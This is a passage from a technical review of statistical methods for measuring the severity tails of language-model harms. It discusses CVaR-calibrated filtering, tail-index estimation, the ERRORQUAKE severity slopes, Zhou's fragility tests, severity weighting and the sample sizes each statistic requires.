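2. For each possible cutoff on the automatic score, the developer takes the worst human rating among the responses below the cutoff, then calculates the CVaR of these ratings over all prompts.
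3. The developer adds a margin for sampling error and picks the loosest cutoff that keeps the result under the limit.
4. In use, the system shows only responses that score below the cutoff. It can keep generating until one passes, or decline to answer.

The CVaR of human-rated harm then stays under the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This holds even if the automatic scores match human ratings poorly, although a poor scorer makes the system discard more responses.

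The guarantee requires that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts and that ratings have a maximum. The version with the smallest margin is valid only for large samples, while two others with larger margins work at any sample size. The experiments used 10,000 prompts and a toxicity classifier in place of human raters.

A limit on CVaR can also allow severe failures. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the limit on the average rating of the worst tenth is 0.25, up to 2.5% of all responses could have the maximum rating.

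### The tail index

The tail index measures how quickly ever worse cases become rare. To estimate it, the evaluator picks a high threshold u and looks only at how far cases exceed it. Extreme-value theory shows that, for many distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution once the threshold is high enough:

**share of excesses larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

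Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. For power laws, ξ is 1/a, where a is the exponent used earlier for wars and earthquakes, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

When ξ is below 1, the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ), so the CVaR of cases above the threshold is u + σ/(1 − ξ). Two models can therefore have the same CVaR but very different extremes:

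| Tail | σ | ξ | Mean excess | Excesses above 2 | Excesses above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 1 in 121 |

A small sample may not show the difference. Even with the heavy tail, about 44% of samples of 100 excesses would contain none above 10.

### Severity slopes in ERRORQUAKE

In ERRORQUAKE, Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and had other language models grade the severity of each error. The scale runs from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A 2 is a substantive mistake, such as the wrong year for a major event, and a 4 is an answer that invents something substantial, such as a statute.

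Wang summarised each model's errors with a slope, b, borrowed from earthquake research:

**log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = constant − b·m**

If the slope b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means that severe errors make up a larger share of the errors above the point where the fit begins. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% intervals for b that did not overlap.

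The count of 85 uses what Wang calls human-consensus scores, and it falls to 31 with the model graders' scores. The paper's human rating study covered only 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 per model. Wang acknowledges that this is too few to estimate each model's slope precisely.

The model graders agreed only moderately with one another. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the average of three people. Their scores also tended to be too high. In a pilot with 100 answers, a person confirmed only about 22% of the errors that the graders had scored 3 or higher.

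The slopes depend heavily on the cutoff, the severity at which the fit begins. Wang's procedure used a separate cutoff for each model, and larger models then tended to have smaller slopes (a correlation of −0.56). With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation became +0.84. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips but relatively more fabrications. The choice of cutoffs may also explain part of the reversal, because most of the models fitted from severity 3 upwards were small, and slopes tend to be steeper near the top of the scale.

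Rankings by slope also changed when Wang merged some of the nine severity levels. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, both far below the passing threshold of 0.85 that Wang had set. The slopes also could not reliably predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models.

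The paper's main example shows how a slope can mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on about 59% of questions, and the graders found almost the same rate of errors at severity 3 or higher, 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions. Ministral made more errors at severity 2 or higher. Yet the slopes were 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, which suggests that DeepSeek has the worse tail. The two slopes describe different parts of the scale because, on the full set of questions, Wang's procedure fitted DeepSeek's from severity 0.5 and Ministral's from 2.5.

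Simple counts of severe errors give better evidence that the error rate misses differences in severity. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates, 61% and 59%, and similar slopes, 1.00 and 1.05. But Llama made three times as many errors at severity 3 or higher, 9,750 per million compared with 3,252. Wang compared such counts directly and found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different rates of severe errors.

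### Zhou's tests of tail shape

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index adds anything to the mean and CVaR. Four open models completed up to 30,000 text prompts each, and a classifier gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions for comparing two tail indices:

- The models have similar means.
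- They have similar CVaRs for the worst tenth.
- At least 500 cases per model exceed the threshold.
- The generalized Pareto distribution fits them.
- The estimates stay stable when the threshold moves.

Even then, a difference counts only if it is larger than 0.10 and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

These conditions ruled out several apparent findings. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Although the pilot had passed the test of fit, it used only the worst 5% of completions, which is 100 per version. With k cases above the threshold for each version, the standard error of the difference is about (1 + ξ)·√(2/k), or 0.26 here, so a difference of 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

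All four models also seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so its tail can't continue like a power law. The scores piled up near 1, and the distribution fitted poorly for three of the four models. Zhou converted each probability s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. At the highest threshold, the indices then fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the fit was acceptable for every model.

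Taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, so a quantity can have a tail index of 1 on its original scale and 0 on a logarithmic scale. The result shows that the heavy tails came from the scoring scale, but it doesn't show which scale matches harm, so the tail of harm could still be heavy.

After these corrections, only one of the six pairs of models had similar means and CVaRs. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10. That comparison used about 300 completions per model, the worst 1% of 30,000, which is below Zhou's minimum of 500. The standard error is about 0.08, so the true difference could be zero or more than 0.2. Zhou therefore concludes only that the study did not detect a large enough effect.

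### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they made different comparisons. Wang took models with similar error rates on factual questions and tested whether their errors differed in severity, rated on a nine-level scale. Zhou scored toxic text by a classifier's probability, took models whose scores had similar means and CVaRs, and tested whether the scores still differed in other ways.

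They also measured different properties of the tail. Wang's formula describes an exponential tail, for which ξ is zero whatever the slope. The slope b is 0.43/σ, so it measures the scale of the excesses rather than the shape of the tail. A pair that differs in slope would normally also differ in CVaR, so Zhou's conditions would exclude it before any comparison of tail indices.

The studies conflict over how much to trust a fitted curve. Wang recommends reporting b with every error rate, but b would probably fail Zhou's stability condition, since moving the cutoff can reverse Wang's conclusions. Rates of severe errors don't have this problem, although they still depend on the graders.

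### From severity levels to harm

The levels on a 0-to-4 scale only put errors in order, so the average score does not measure average harm. To add up harm, someone has to judge how much worse each level is than the one below.

People find that judgement hard. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that raters may agree that financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and less serious than bodily harm, but would probably disagree about how far apart these harms are. Raters can disagree even about which harms are severe. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications, and their average agreement was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More data doesn't help if the levels have the wrong values. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ranked scores as evenly spaced can reverse the apparent direction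 of an effect, however large the sample.

One solution is to use only the order of the severity scores. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) records the most severe problem in each response instead of adding the scores, and separately counts the kinds of problem present. Another option is to report the probability of exceeding a chosen level, as Eshra and colleagues do for extremely long and repetitive responses. Neither method requires judging how far apart the scores are, but neither gives an expected harm. If one model has a larger number of moderate failures and another has a larger number of severe ones, the order alone isn't enough to determine which is riskier.

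Explicit weights specify how much each level of harm counts, but published weights vary widely. For medical errors, Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harm 1:8:24, whereas *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness, weights areas of use 1:2:3. If mild failures were ten times as common as severe ones, severe failures would contribute 2.4 times as much harm as mild ones under the medical weights and 0.3 times as much under the fairness weights.

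The choice of severity threshold can change which model looks safer. In ERRORQUAKE, Mistral-Small-4-119B made fewer errors than Ministral-14B at severity 2 or higher, but more at severity 3 or higher. The table gives the total harm per million questions from all errors scored 2 or higher, where an error scored exactly 2 counts as one unit.

| Effect of one extra point of severity | Mistral-Small-4-119B | Ministral-14B | Safer model |
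|---|---|---|---|
| No more harm | 71,000 | 100,000 | Mistral-Small |
| Twice the harm | 83,000 | 111,000 | Mistral-Small |
| Five times the harm | 126,000 | 139,000 | Mistral-Small |
| Ten times the harm | 217,000 | 185,000 | Ministral |

The order changes when each point multiplies harm by just under seven.

Steeper weights also make the result less certain. These rates come from about 4,000 questions, and a single Mistral-Small answer with a score of 4 contributes 25,000 of the 217,000 units in the bottom row. The standard error of the difference in that row is about 40,000, which is larger than the difference. In the row where harm doubles, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors.

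The weights also determine whether severe errors cause most of the harm. If each point multiplies harm by ten, Wang's slope b equals the power-law exponent a, and severe errors cause most of the harm when it is below 1. If each point doubles harm, a is b/0.30. A model with a slope of 0.9 would then have an exponent of 3, and its milder errors would cause most of the harm.

### Choosing a statistic for the sample size

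The number of cases in the tail limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate CVaR. For an exponential tail with k cases, the standard error is about σ·√(2/k), where σ is the mean excess. That is 0.21σ for the 45 worst prompts in *SHARP* and 0.14σ for 100 prompts. Heavier tails require more cases for the same precision, and if the shape parameter ξ is 0.5 or higher, the usual standard error is unreliable because the variance is infinite.

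Tail indices need far larger samples. By Zhou's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 in tail index between two light-tailed models requires about 390 cases above the threshold for each model. A difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570, and a difference of 0.05 about 6,280. If the threshold marks the worst 5%, each model needs about 7,900, 31,400 and 125,600 prompts, respectively. Zhou's full set of conditions is stricter, so even these samples may be too small.

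A rough guide, for tests in which most cases have some measurable harm, is:

| Cases per model | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|
| 100 | The number of failures at each severity level, with upper limits where there are none |
| 1,000 | The mean, the share of cases above each severity level, and CVaR for the worst tenth |
| 10,000 | CVaR for the worst 1%, and a tail index only if the expected difference is well above 0.2 |
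| 50,000 or more | A tail index that can reveal differences of 0.1 to 0.15, checked at several thresholds |

When failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of cases for describing severity. A million responses with 20 failures provide only 20 severities, which are enough to list and read but too few to fit a curve.
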